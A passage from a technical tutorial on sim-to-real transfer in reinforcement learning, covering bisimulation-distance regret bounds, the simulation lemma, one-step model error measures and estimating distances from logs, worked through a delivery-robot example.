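max over s′ of [V₂*(s′) − V₂^π(s′)] ≤ 2/(1−γ) · max over s′ of d(f(s′), s′) + (1+γ)/(1−γ) · max over s of [V₁*(s) − V₁^π(s)]

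The left side is the largest regret in any real state. On the right, the first maximum is the largest distance between a real state and the simulator state that stands in for it. The second is the training shortfall, the regret of π inside the simulator, which is zero if training found the best simulated policy.

In the robot example, f matches states by name, but it doesn't have to. Leaving the second packing station C out of the simulator doesn't increase the bound if f maps the real C to the simulated G, since the two are at distance zero. Choosing the nearest simulator state for every real state makes the bound as small as possible. This doesn't lower the bound for simulator 1, where the nearest state to the real A is already the simulated A.

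To prove the bound, write ε for the largest distance, ρ for the training shortfall and r for the largest real regret. For a real state s′ and its stand-in s, the regret is the sum of three differences:

- V₂*(s′) − V₁*(s), the real optimum against the simulated optimum
- V₁*(s) − V₁^π(s), the training shortfall at s
- V₁^π(s) − V₂^π(s′), the policy's value in the simulator against its value in reality

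The difference between the optima is at most ε, by the inequality above, and the training shortfall is at most ρ.

The difference between the policy's two values is harder to bound, because ε limits differences between optimal values and π may not be optimal in either MDP. The robot takes the same action in both MDPs, so the two values differ by the difference in immediate reward plus γ times the difference in the expected value of the next state. The value of π in a next state is the optimal value minus what π loses there. The rewards and optimal values together contribute at most ε, by the same dual argument as before. The policy loses at most ρ in the next state in the simulator and at most r in reality. Both losses are discounted by γ, so the total is at most ε + γρ + γr.

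Adding up the three limits gives

r ≤ 2ε + (1+γ)ρ + γr

The unknown regret r is on both sides. Moving γr to the left and dividing by 1 − γ gives the theorem.

The bound has a factor of 2 because the simulator can be wrong about both the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the robot follows. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which accounts for a loss of up to 2ε at every step, forever.

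At γ = 0.9, a training shortfall of 0.1 adds 1.9 to the bound, because the shortfall is multiplied by (1+γ)/(1−γ) = 19. A small change in the proof reduces this factor. If the robot takes π's action once in the simulator and then acts optimally, it loses at most ρ. Taking the same action once in reality and then acting optimally therefore loses at most 2ε + ρ, and summing over all steps gives r ≤ (2ε + ρ)/(1−γ). The factor is now 10, so the same shortfall adds only 1. This is still too high when the simulator is perfect, because the real regret then equals the training shortfall.

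In their wireless paper, Tao and colleagues note a practical advantage of adding the two terms: one team can reduce the distance without knowing which policy the robot will use, while another reduces the shortfall without using the real system. However, the engineer has to know the shortfall. Value iteration can compute it in a simulator with a few thousand states. For a neural network trained in a physics simulator, nobody knows the optimal value, and comparing the policy with the best one found so far can underestimate the shortfall.

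### What Castro and Precup's bound left out

Castro and Precup's guarantee covers only the optimal policy of the source MDP, so it has no term for how far a trained policy falls short of optimal. Tao and colleagues also object that it bounds only the loss from a single action. A transferred policy may repeat the same mistake, and its total loss can then be much larger.

Suppose a robot is holding a parcel at a hatch. If it hands the parcel in, it earns a single reward and the task ends. If it moves on, it earns nothing for that step. In the simulator, moving on takes it to a second hatch, where handing in the parcel earns slightly more, but in reality something blocks its wheels and it stays where it is. At the second hatch, moving on leaves the robot in place in both models.

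| | Simulator | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for handing in at the first hatch | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Reward for handing in at the second hatch | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| Where "move on" leads from the first hatch | second hatch | first hatch |

With γ = 0.9, moving on is worth 0.9 × 0.845 = 0.7605 in the simulator, just above the 0.76 for handing in the parcel at once, so training picks "move on". The real robot then tries to move on forever and gets no reward. It could have had 0.80, so its regret is 0.80.

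The simulated second hatch is 0.045 from the real first hatch, which is the difference in their rewards. At the first hatch, the two models differ by 0.04 for handing in and by 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.0405 for moving on, so the larger difference is 0.0405.

A robot that moves on once by mistake and then hands in the parcel gets 0.72, so it loses 0.08. A guarantee for one action could be about that small and still be correct, but the robot that never stops trying loses ten times as much, 0.8. The theorem of Tao and colleagues gives a limit of 20 × 0.0405 = 0.81, just above this true regret. The factor 1/(1−γ) therefore cannot be removed from the theorem in general.

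### The bound for the delivery robot

For the delivery robot, the same theorem is much less useful. The fast route is best in simulator 1, but in reality it is worth 7.2 and the slow route is worth 7.65, so the regret is 0.45. The largest distance is 1.8 and the training shortfall is zero, so the bound is 20 × 1.8 = 36. This bound is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 10 here.

A better simulator would have a smaller distance. We can see how much better it would have to be by keeping simulator 1, in which the fast route never fails, and varying the real chance p that the robot breaks down. The fast route is then worth 9(1 − p) in reality, the distance at A is 9p, and the bound is 180p.

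| Real chance of breaking down | Real value of fast route | Regret | Distance at A | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.91 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 8.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 9 |
| 10% | 8.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 18 |
| 15% | 7.65 | 0 | 1.35 | 27 |
| 20% | 7.20 | 0.45 | 1.80 | 36 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 3.15 | 4.50 | 90 |

The bound is below 10 only when p is less than about 5.6 per cent, but the regret is zero until p passes 15 per cent, when the slow route becomes the better choice. So in this example, the bound is informative only when the regret is zero.

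Guaranteeing that the robot loses at most 1 would require a largest distance of at most 0.05, even with perfect training. The real chance of breaking down would then have to be within about 0.56 percentage points of the simulated one. Measuring a probability that precisely on a real robot would take hundreds of runs or more, and the robot would break down in some of them.

### Where the slack comes from

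We can follow the proof with the numbers for simulator 1 and see where 0.45 turns into 36. The three differences at A are

- 7.65 − 9 = −1.35 between the real and simulated optima
- 9 − 9 = 0 for the training shortfall
- 9 − 7.2 = 1.8 between the policy's simulated and real values

The two terms, 1.8 and −1.35, add up to 0.45, the exact regret. The proof discards the minus sign, which gives 3.15. It then replaces 1.35 with the largest distance, 1.8, which gives 3.6.

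The sign matters because a simulator that is too optimistic about the fast route overestimates both the best achievable value and the value of the policy it recommends, and the two errors partly cancel. A pessimistic simulator can be at the same distance without causing any regret. If the simulated robot broke down 40 per cent of the time on the fast route and the real one 20 per cent, the distance would again be 1.8 and the bound 36, but training would choose the slow route, which is the right choice in reality.

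The remaining factor of ten comes from 1/(1−γ), which allows for a loss of 3.6 at every step. The delivery robot makes only one choice that matters, because every action has the same result after it leaves A. So 3.6 is already a valid limit on its regret.

The same reasoning gives an intermediate bound for a well-trained policy. If the robot faces at most k choices that matter, each can cost at most 2ε, and the regret is at most

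2ε · (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

This limit is 2ε for k = 1 and approaches the full theorem's limit as k grows. With the distance of 1.8 and five choices that matter, it is about 14.7 instead of 36. The smaller limit helps only if the engineer can count those choices, which is possible for a delivery route but hardly possible for a robot that adjusts its joints many times a second.

The bound is loose partly because the distance includes errors that cannot change any decision. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that it adds 0.01 to the reward at every step. Every policy's return rises by 0.1, so the best simulated policy is also the best real one. Yet the distance between corresponding real and simulated states is 0.1, and the bound on regret is 2.

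Both maxima in the theorem also run over all states, including those that a good policy would never visit. If the simulator had a large error in a storage room that the robot could enter but has no reason to, the error would raise the bound for every policy. States that the robot cannot reach are easier to deal with, because an engineer can delete them before computing the distance.

### When actions have no fixed counterpart

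The theorem above uses the distance that matches actions by name. Tao and colleagues later proved a version for simulators and robots with different actions, in which a table g translates each simulated action into a real one. It has the form

r ≤ [ max d + max δ + (1+γ)ρ ] / (1−γ)

where δ is the distance between a simulated action and its translation, and d is the distance that lets every action find its own counterpart. If the table translates each simulated action into the nearest real one, δ is never larger than d, and the bound returns to the earlier form with 2/(1−γ).

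The extra term matters for simulator 3 with its labels swapped. There d is zero, so the shorter form would give a bound of zero, but copying the policy's commands unchanged causes a regret of 0.45. With the commands copied this way, δ is 2.61 and the full bound is 26.1. With a table that swaps the two commands back, both the bound and the regret are zero.

Tao and colleagues note that when the simulator and the real system have the same actions, leaving the commands unchanged typically meets the condition for the shorter form. Simulator 1 is an exception, because its fast action is closer to the real slow action than to the real fast one. The bound for unchanged commands still happens to be 36, because d and δ are both 1.8. An engineer who plans to copy commands unchanged can avoid the problem by using the distance that matches actions by name.

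### The effect of the discount factor

The factor 2/(1−γ) is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. The distance also grows with γ, because the future reward a robot loses by breaking down counts for more. For simulator 1, the distance at A is 0.2 × γ/(1−γ), so the bound grows with the square of 1/(1−γ), while the most any policy can lose grows only with 1/(1−γ).

| γ | 2/(1−γ) | Most any policy can lose | Bound for simulator 1 | Actual regret | Bound is informative if p is below |
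|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 | 36 | 0.45 | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 100 | 3,960 | 4.95 | 0.51% |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 399,600 | 49.95 | 0.05% |

At γ = 0.5 the bound for simulator 1 is informative, although it is 16 times the regret. But at that discount factor a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, and few robot tasks are that short. A controller that acts 50 times a second needs γ = 0.99 to give any real weight to rewards two seconds away.

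Many systems have no natural discount factor. A warehouse operator, for example, usually wants to maximize parcels per hour, an average reward that weights every hour equally. Tao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory. Most of its results involve dividing by 1 − γ, so they become infinite as γ approaches 1.

Multiplying a discounted return by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of reward per step, which links discounted reward to average reward. For simulator 1, the regret per step approaches 0.05 as γ approaches 1, the difference between 0.85 on the slow route and an average of 0.80 on the fast one. The bound per step is 2ε, which grows without limit because the distance does. It stays finite only if the effect of the simulator's errors dies out over time. A reward error of 0.01 at every step is enough to push the bound above 1, the highest possible reward per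 step, once γ is above 0.98. A distance designed for average reward would have to avoid this accumulation, which Tao and colleagues leave to future research.

### Twice the largest distance

The bound is very loose. In trials on randomly generated MDPs, Tao and colleagues also plotted twice the largest distance, which is the bound without its factor 1/(1−γ). The regret stayed below this smaller value in every trial, including those at γ = 0.9, and the smaller value was much closer to the regret than the full bound was. They present this as an observation "pending formal proof" and suggest it could guide practical work.

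For the delivery robot, the rule gives a limit of 3.6. This is eight times the actual regret, but it is below the maximum possible loss of 10, so it is still somewhat useful to the engineer. The limit is correct because the robot makes only one choice that matters.

The example of the robot at the hatch shows that the rule can't be proved in general for the distance that matches actions by name. Twice the largest distance is 0.081, but the regret is 0.80, almost ten times as much. Matching each action to its nearest counterpart instead doesn't change these numbers. The misprinted Hausdorff formula gives a distance of at least 0.76 at the first hatch, so the example doesn't refute the rule for that formula. But the formula can give identical MDPs a nonzero distance, which makes it a poor basis for prediction.

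The trials probably missed such cases because random MDPs rarely contain them. The robot at the hatch loses so much because its wrong action returns it to the same state, where it chooses the same wrong action again. In a random MDP, an action usually leads to one of many states, and the policy is unlikely to make the largest possible error in all of them. Real machines do get stuck this way, for example when a gripper keeps closing beside an object or a wheeled robot keeps driving into a kerb that the simulator left out.

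Twice the distance is therefore a reasonable limit on the regret from one bad decision, and for a well-trained policy this limit is proven. It limits the total regret only when the policy cannot repeat the mistake. Before using this limit, an engineer should check whether an action that succeeds in simulation can leave the real robot where it started.

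## Measuring one-step model error instead

Few engineers compute a bisimulation distance before they deploy a policy. Engineers usually check a simulator by starting it in a state the real robot was in, giving it the same action, and comparing the simulated next state with the real one. Computing this one-step error requires no sweeps over pairs of states, and often no reward function. But the error ignores everything after the next state, which limits how well it predicts regret.

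### Four ways to measure it

Replay error is the most direct measure. Engineers log runs of the real robot, reset the simulator to a logged state, apply the logged action, and average the squared difference between the simulated and real next states. Some instead let the simulator continue from its own predictions, so errors accumulate. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a paper on legged robots, reports the error of its learned dynamics models this way over 100 steps.

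Engineers also use such logs to calibrate a simulator, adjusting friction, mass and other parameters until it reproduces the recorded motion. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a correction fitted to one set of motions may hide an error elsewhere in the system, and recommends tests at speeds, loads and contact points outside the fitting data. Such tests also reveal structural errors that no parameter value can fix, such as a model that leaves out the twisting of a cable.

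Squared error has a weakness when outcomes depend on chance. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) explain in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* that a deterministic model fitted by minimizing squared error learns the average outcome. Suppose the delivery robot stops 2 metres short of station G when it breaks down on the fast route. The average outcome of the real fast action is then 0.4 metres short of G, where the real robot never ends up. The fast action is worth 9 in the simulator if that point counts as the station and 0 if it doesn't, but its true value is 7.2.

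A likelihood measure avoids this by scoring whole distributions. For each logged transition, the engineer takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the simulator assigned to the observed outcome, then averages these values over all the transitions. A lower score is better. The score is infinite if the simulator assigned probability 0 to any observed outcome.

The other two measures compare the simulator's next-state distribution with the real one, using either total variation distance or a Wasserstein distance with a fixed physical transport cost, such as distance in metres. The Wasserstein measure differs from the bisimulation distance only in how the transport cost is defined.

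To compare the four, we can put the second station, C, 20 metres beyond G and add a simulator that is perfect except that its fast action breaks the robot 10 per cent of the time instead of 20. In this ten-per-cent simulator, the fast action is worth 8.1 and the slow one 7.65, so training picks the fast action.

| Fast action from A | Perfect simulator | Simulator 1 | Simulator 3 | Ten-per-cent simulator |
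|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared replay error of the average prediction (m²) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 16.6 | 0.68 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.50 | infinite | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Wasserstein distance in metres | 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Bisimulation distance | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Regret of the trained policy | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

All four one-step measures wrongly rate the ten-per-cent simulator as the best of the three imperfect ones. A policy trained there loses 0.45, while one trained in simulator 3 loses nothing. Simulator 3 scores badly in metres only because the second station is far away. Moving the station closer would improve the score without changing any policy's return. Likelihood at least ranks simulator 3 above simulator 1, because it heavily penalizes a simulator that rules out an event that occurs in reality.

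### The simulation lemma

One-step error has a regret bound of its own, which rests on a result called the simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to analyse how a learning program should explore. It limits how far the value of one policy π can differ between two MDPs with the same states and actions. For rewards between 0 and 1,

|V₁^π(s) − V₂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γ · TV/(1−γ)²

where ε_R is the largest error in the reward and TV is the largest total variation distance for any state and action. For simulator 1, ε_R is 0 and TV is 0.2, so the limit is 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 18. The true difference for the fast policy is 1.8, and the largest possible one is 10.

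The lemma's usual proof follows the Bellman equation. In one step, a model misplaces at most a fraction TV of the probability. Each unit of misplaced probability changes the value by at most 1/(1−γ), discounted by one step, so the one-step error is at most 1.8 for simulator 1. The proof then adds the error in the next state's value, which includes another 1.8, and so on at every later step.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, identified the flaw in this sum. After five steps, it has misplaced 5 × 0.2 = 100 per cent of the probability, and it goes on to misplace more. They tracked instead how much probability the two models still place on the same states. At each step, at least a share 1 − TV of that overlap survives, so after t steps it is at least (1 − TV)ᵗ. For simulator 1 that is 33 per cent after five steps and 11 per cent after ten. Inside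 the overlap, the two models differ only by the reward error, and outside it they differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

|V₁^π(s) − V₂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−TV))

For simulator 1 this is 10 − 1/0.28, or about 6.43. The original lemma is the linear approximation of this formula for small errors, so the two nearly agree when the simulator is very accurate.

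Lobel and Parr also constructed two MDPs that reach the formula exactly, which proves that it cannot be improved without further assumptions. For the delivery robot, such a pair could be a station where the simulated robot stays for ever and the real one has a 20 per cent chance of breaking down at every step. The station is worth 10 in simulation and 1/0.28 = 3.57 in reality, so the difference is 6.43. The robot in our example takes the same risk only once, and the difference is 1.8. The largest one-step error is 0.2 in both cases, because it does not depend on how often the robot encounters the error.

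With γ = 0.99, the original lemma bounds the difference for simulator 1 at 1,980, and the new formula bounds it at 95.2. The true difference is 19.8, and the largest possible is 100. The new bound never exceeds the largest possible difference, but for long tasks it comes close unless the one-step error is tiny.

Applying the lemma twice, once to the best real policy and once to the policy from the simulator, gives a bound on regret. For simulator 1 the original lemma gives 36, the same as the bisimulation bound, and the tight version gives 12.9. The tight bound drops below 10 when the real chance of breaking down is under 11.1 per cent, and the bisimulation bound does so when the chance is under 5.6 per cent. Both thresholds lie in the range where the regret is zero. The one-step argument also counts any training shortfall once, whereas the bisimulation theorem multiplies it by 19 at this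 discount factor.

So the one-step bound is better for simulator 1. For simulator 3, the tight lemma again gives 12.9, while the bisimulation distance correctly gives 0.

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training humanoid robots, gives a similar bound for the physical Wasserstein distance. The performance gap of any policy is at most γ/(1−γ) · L · Δ, where Δ is the largest Wasserstein distance between simulated and real next states, and L is the greatest difference in value per metre between any two states. G and B are 2 metres apart and differ by 10 in value, so L is at least 5. With L = 5, the bound for simulator 1 is 9 × 5 × 0.4 = 18, the same as the simulation lemma's. For simulator 3 it is 180, because the formula applies the greatest value difference per metre to the whole 20 metres between two equally good stations.

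### The total-variation substitute for the bisimulation distance

Tao and colleagues offer a cheap replacement for their own distance, for problems in which the exact one takes too long to compute:

d_TV(s, s) = max over a of { |R₁(s,a) − R₂(s,a)| + γR̄/(1−γ) · TV(P₁(·|s,a), P₂(·|s,a)) }

The expression in braces comes from the earlier limit on the distance between namesakes, and R̄ is the same largest reward difference. The formula looks like the bisimulation distance, except that the distance no longer appears on the right-hand side. This one-step measure adds the reward error to the transition error and gives all misplaced probability the largest possible weight, which is 10 in the robot example.

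The formula takes on the order of |A|·|S|² elementary operations in total, or about 50 for the delivery robot. For the network of base stations described earlier, it takes about 66 trillion, whereas the exact method has to solve that many linear programs in every sweep.

The resulting bound on regret for a fully trained policy is 2/(1−γ)² times the largest d_TV. At A, d_TV is 0.9 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.8 for simulator 1, and the bound is 200 × 1.8 = 360. Simulator 3 has the same total variation distance and therefore the same bound, although its exact distance is 0 and it causes no regret. The substitute matches states by name, so arriving at C instead of G counts the same as breaking down.

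For simulator 1, the substitute happens to equal the exact distance, since the misplaced probability really does move from G to B. The bound is still ten times the exact one, because of a step in the proof of that earlier limit. If D is the largest distance between namesakes, the proof's transport plan gives, for simulator 1,

D ≤ 1.8 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) × D

which solves to D ≤ 1.8/0.28 = 6.43. Tao and colleagues get the earlier figure of 18 because they drop the factor (1 − 0.2). It is the same term that Lobel and Parr keep, and keeping it gives the same 6.43. The regret bound then falls from 360 to about 129.

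That is still far worse than the 12.9 that the tight simulation lemma gives with the same total variation distance. The bisimulation theorem multiplies by 2/(1−γ) to cover repeated mistakes, even though the total-variation bound on D already sums errors over all future steps. An engineer who has only total variation distances is therefore better off using the simulation lemma directly. The bisimulation theorem's extra factor is worthwhile only when the distance accounts for which states are equivalent.

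### Does a more accurate model give a better policy?

Bounds describe the worst case, and one-step error might still predict well in typical cases. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) tested this on programs that learn a model of a system from data and then plan with it. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. They compared the likelihood each model assigned to held-out transitions with the average reward a planner earned using that model over ten trials.

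Models with higher likelihood on held-out transitions tended to yield more reward when the transitions came from expert runs, but there was no clear trend when they covered the whole range of states and actions. A good policy visits only a small part of that range, so accuracy elsewhere matters little.

In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a cart-pole model that gave a reward of 176 and searched for small changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They changed only the last layer of the network, about 1 per cent of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, averaged over five trials, and the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that high likelihood doesn't guarantee good control, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

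They called the problem objective mismatch, because one program learns to predict and another uses its predictions to earn reward. As a partial remedy, they gave more weight to training data near an expert's path. This reduced the data needed for the cart-pole task, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) finds the same mismatch in newer models that predict a compressed description of a scene instead of the scene itself.

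The best evidence for one-step measures comes from a real robot hand. Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained a network alongside each policy, in the same simulations, to predict the next change of state. They computed the network's average negative log-likelihood on about 500 recordings of real robot hands turning a block. The score measures how improbable real motion is under a network trained only on simulated motion. Computing it doesn't require running a new policy on the hand.

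To test the score, they tried eight snapshots from three training runs 20 times each on the real hand. Each attempt lasted until the hand dropped the block or completed 50 rotations.

| Training run | Snapshot | Score (lower is better) | Mean successful rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 2 | 61.6 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 3 | 59.4 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 58.6 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 58.8 | 3.70 |
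| 3 | 1 | 73.7 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2 | 59.0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 63.0 | 2.55 |

The score has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the real results, where 1 means the same order. It was also a better predictor than the variety of simulated conditions in training, which kept growing in the first run after performance had levelled off. However, most of the agreement comes from the two worst snapshots. In the third run, the score correctly predicted a decline from the second snapshot to the third, but a decline of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.43).

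Results for older policies show the same limit. Two block-turning policies trained with the same algorithm had scores of 59.4 and 59.5, yet one averaged 30.7 rotations and the other 16.5. Scores also can't be compared across algorithms when the prediction networks have different designs. In a Rubik's cube test, one policy was run on several hands in different states of wear, and the score ranked the eight deployments correctly. But the score was computed from recordings of those same deployments, so this was not an advance prediction.

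Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer between simulations, using nine versions that the policy had not trained in. Performance varied almost linearly with the score. The paper reports the fit as R² = −0.99, which is impossible for a straight-line fit with an intercept, so −0.99 is probably the correlation coefficient.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Lambert and colleagues compared models that a planner could exploit, while the robot hand policies never used the prediction network to choose actions. The hand experiments also varied training conditions widely, so the differences in score were large. A likelihood score seems useful for separating bad training setups from decent ones, but not for choosing between decent ones.

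### Which errors a simulator must avoid

Training favours errors that inflate the simulated reward. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, a learned dynamics model predicts stable walking for a policy that fails badly in the physics simulator the model was meant to imitate. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that better average accuracy doesn't prevent such failures, because optimization steers the policy towards the points where the model is too optimistic. The same paper describes judging video-generating models by image quality as a new case of objective mismatch.

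The robot at the hatch, from the previous section, shows that the average model error can be tiny even when the policy fails completely. Its simulator is wrong about where "move on" leads from the first hatch. If only one in a thousand logged steps is such a move, the average total variation distance is 0.001, yet the trained policy keeps trying that move forever and gets none of the reward it could have collected.

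*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) therefore replaces the average with a maximum, and proves that a planner's regret depends on the largest difference between the predicted and true cost of any plan it considers. If no prediction is wrong by more than e, the chosen plan can look better than the best one only if their true costs are within 2e of each other. For simulator 1, the predicted return is wrong by 1.8 for the fast plan and 0 for the slow plan, which limits the regret to 3.6. For simulator 3, the limit is 0. The maximum is no longer a one-step measure, and computing it requires the true cost of every plan considered.

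Even an error in a plan's value may be harmless. A simulator has no regret if, in every state, the best simulated action is also the best real one. Writing Q*(s,a) for the value of taking action a and then acting optimally, Anand and colleagues state the condition as

argmax over a of Q₁*(s,a) = argmax over a of Q₂*(s,a), for every state s

The delivery robot meets this condition in any simulator where the fast route breaks the robot more than 15 per cent of the time, so the pessimistic simulator from the previous section does no harm. The ten-per-cent simulator has a smaller error but leads to a loss of 0.45. One-step measures don't show whether an error is in the harmful direction.

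The condition suggests tuning a simulator for good decisions instead of accurate predictions. *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality* (Anand, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) does this with two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy in the simulator. The outer loop runs the policy in the real system, estimates how each simulator parameter affects the trained policy, and changes the parameters in the direction that raises the real return.

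One test started with a simulated quadcopter at half the correct mass and used a second copy of the simulator in place of the real system. The mass settled at a wrong value, but the tuned policy still held its position almost optimally. Replay error would still have penalized the wrong mass. A drawback of the method is that each round of tuning needs new runs on the real system.

*Sim2Act* (2026) stays closer to ordinary calibration. It trains a simulator against a second program, the calibrator. The calibrator gives more weight to prediction errors that would change the ranking of actions, and the simulator learns to reduce the weighted error, so training corrects the most consequential errors first.

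Another approach is to train in several simulators whose errors differ. Lei and colleagues trained humanoid policies in three simulators at once and tested them in a fourth, where the success rate was 52.8 per cent higher than after training in one of the three alone. They prove that a mixture of simulators beats any single one, but the proof assumes that some mixture is closer to reality than any of its members. The delivery robot, for example, really breaks down 20 per cent of the time. An equal mixture of simulators with breakdown rates of 0 and 40 per cent matches this exactly, but an equal mixture of 0 and 10 per cent gives 5 per cent, which is less accurate than the second simulator alone.

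### Where the bisimulation distance fits

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, rank four notions of a faithful simulator from the strictest to the weakest:

- **Trajectories:** every policy produces the same distribution of whole runs in both models.
- **One-step dynamics:** the next-state distributions match for the relevant states and actions.
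- **Policy values:** every policy earns the same return in both models.
- **Optimal value:** the best achievable return is the same.

The first two notions are nearly the same if the one-step match covers every state and action, but they differ when engineers check only the states that certain policies visit. The last notion does not ensure transfer, because two MDPs can have the same best return but different best policies.

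The paper doesn't place the bisimulation distance in this order, but two more simulators show where it belongs. In the "gamble" simulator, the slow action leads to G with probability 0.85 and to B with probability 0.15, and the fast action is modelled correctly. The slow action is still worth 7.65. In the "lucky" simulator, the fast action succeeds 85 per cent of the time, and the slow action always breaks the robot. The best simulated return is again 7.65, but it now comes from the fast action.

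| Does the simulator match reality in… | Simulator 3 | Gamble | Lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| trajectories? | no | no | no |
| one-step dynamics? | no | no | no |
| bisimulation (distance 0 at A)? | yes | no | no |
| policy values? | yes | yes | no |
| optimal value? | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret of the trained policy | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

A zero bisimulation distance is a weaker condition than matching one-step dynamics, because equivalent states can replace each other, but it is usually a stronger condition than matching policy values. The gamble simulator gives every policy the correct return, but its distance at A is 0.9 × (0.85 × 1.5 + 0.15 × 8.5), or about 2.3, because the distance compares the distributions over next states, not just their average values.

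The order has one exception. If two states are equivalent but a policy acts well in one and badly in the other, its return can differ between two models at distance zero. An optimal policy acts well in both states, but a neural network trained far more often on one of them might not.

Dann and colleagues favour matching policy values, so that each policy has the same value in the simulator as in the real environment. Their example is a world that contains a television showing static. A simulator that leaves out the static reproduces trajectories badly, but is perfect for any policy whose reward doesn't depend on the static. For everyday use they recommend a one-step error weighted by how often the relevant policies visit each state and action. They also recommend making it "value-aware", meaning that errors count more where they affect the return. They usually suggest measuring the error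 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which a model's average negative log-likelihood exceeds that of a perfect model.

However, that divergence does not account for values. For the fast action, it is 0.23 for simulator 3 and 0.04 for the ten-per-cent simulator, so weighting it by visits alone would still select the ten-per-cent simulator, which leads to regret.

Dann and colleagues' main proposal takes the return into account. It is a game in which one player looks for the policy with the largest performance gap and the other changes the simulator to shrink that gap. The largest gap is 0 for simulator 3 and 0.9 for the ten-per-cent simulator, which ranks them correctly. They prove that finding the worst policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's one-step error as the reward. In their experiments on continuous control, the method reduced prediction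 error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best possible performance. On a physical robot, the search would need real data from the places where the simulator is most wrong, and people may not want to send the robot there.

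## Estimating the distance from real data

The calculations so far have used the real robot's transition probabilities, which an engineer never has. The engineer usually has a log, where each record gives the robot's state, the action it took, the reward it earned and the state it reached next. In December 2025, Tao and colleagues published an algorithm that computes a distance from such a log. It also needs the simulator's exact transition probabilities and a finite list of states.

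### From a log to a distance

The algorithm first builds a model of the real environment. It counts the records for each state and action, and keeps a state if the count for at least one of its actions reaches a threshold that the engineer sets. It then deletes every record that starts or ends outside the kept states and computes its estimates from the rest. For example, if 80 of the 100 remaining records of the fast action at A end at G, the estimated probability of reaching G is 0.8.

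The sweeps need a closed set of simulator states, meaning that no action leads out of the set. To build it, the algorithm starts with the states it kept from the log and adds every state that the simulator can reach from them. It then runs the same sweeps as in the exact calculation, between the kept real states and this closed set.

The way the engineer builds the real model can reverse the answer. Suppose the engineer sends the delivery robot along each route from A 400 times, and after each run tries both actions once in the place where the robot ended up. The fast route breaks the robot in 80 of its 400 runs, which matches the true rate of 20 per cent. For each action, the log then has 320 records at G, 400 at M and 80 at B.

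With a threshold of 50, the algorithm keeps all four places the robot has been and computes the correct distances at A. With a threshold of 100, it leaves out B and deletes the 80 records that end there. The other 320 fast runs all reached G, so the estimated chance of breaking down is zero. Simulator 1, in which the fast route never fails, then appears to match reality perfectly. Simulator 3, which has the correct breakdown rate, appears wrong because the algorithm adds B back to the simulator's states but not to the real ones.

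| Estimated distance at A | Simulator 1 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 50 (the true distances) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Threshold 100, deleting records that leave the set | 0 | 1.8 |
| Threshold 100, treating those records as the worst case | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Regret of the trained policy | 0.45 | 0 |

With the deleted records, the bound on regret for simulator 1 would be zero, although the true regret is 0.45.

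This can easily happen, because rare outcomes have the fewest records and a high threshold removes them first. Failures also tend to end the logging. If someone switches the robot off after each breakdown, no record starts at B, and even the lowest threshold excludes it. The engineer can fix this by adding B by hand as a state from which the robot never earns any reward.

The third row of the table shows a more cautious alternative that Tao and colleagues don't discuss. It keeps the probability of leaving the set and assumes that whatever lies outside is as far as possible from every simulator state, here at distance 10. Missing states then can't make the estimate too low. But here the two simulators tie, so the engineer can't choose between them. An engineer who does delete the records should at least check what share of them disappeared, which here is a fifth of all fast runs.

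A low threshold causes a different problem. One well-sampled action is enough to keep a state, but the distance compares all actions. If the log has 400 slow runs from A and only three fast ones, the algorithm keeps A and estimates the fast action from three runs. There is about a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three succeed, in which case simulator 1 looks perfect again. If the log has no fast runs, the algorithm has no data for estimating that action, and the published version doesn't cover this case. Requiring enough samples of every action would avoid both problems, but it would exclude A, the state where the robot starts. An engineer with such a log could still estimate the on-policy distance for the slow route, which doesn't involve the fast action.

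### What merging states costs

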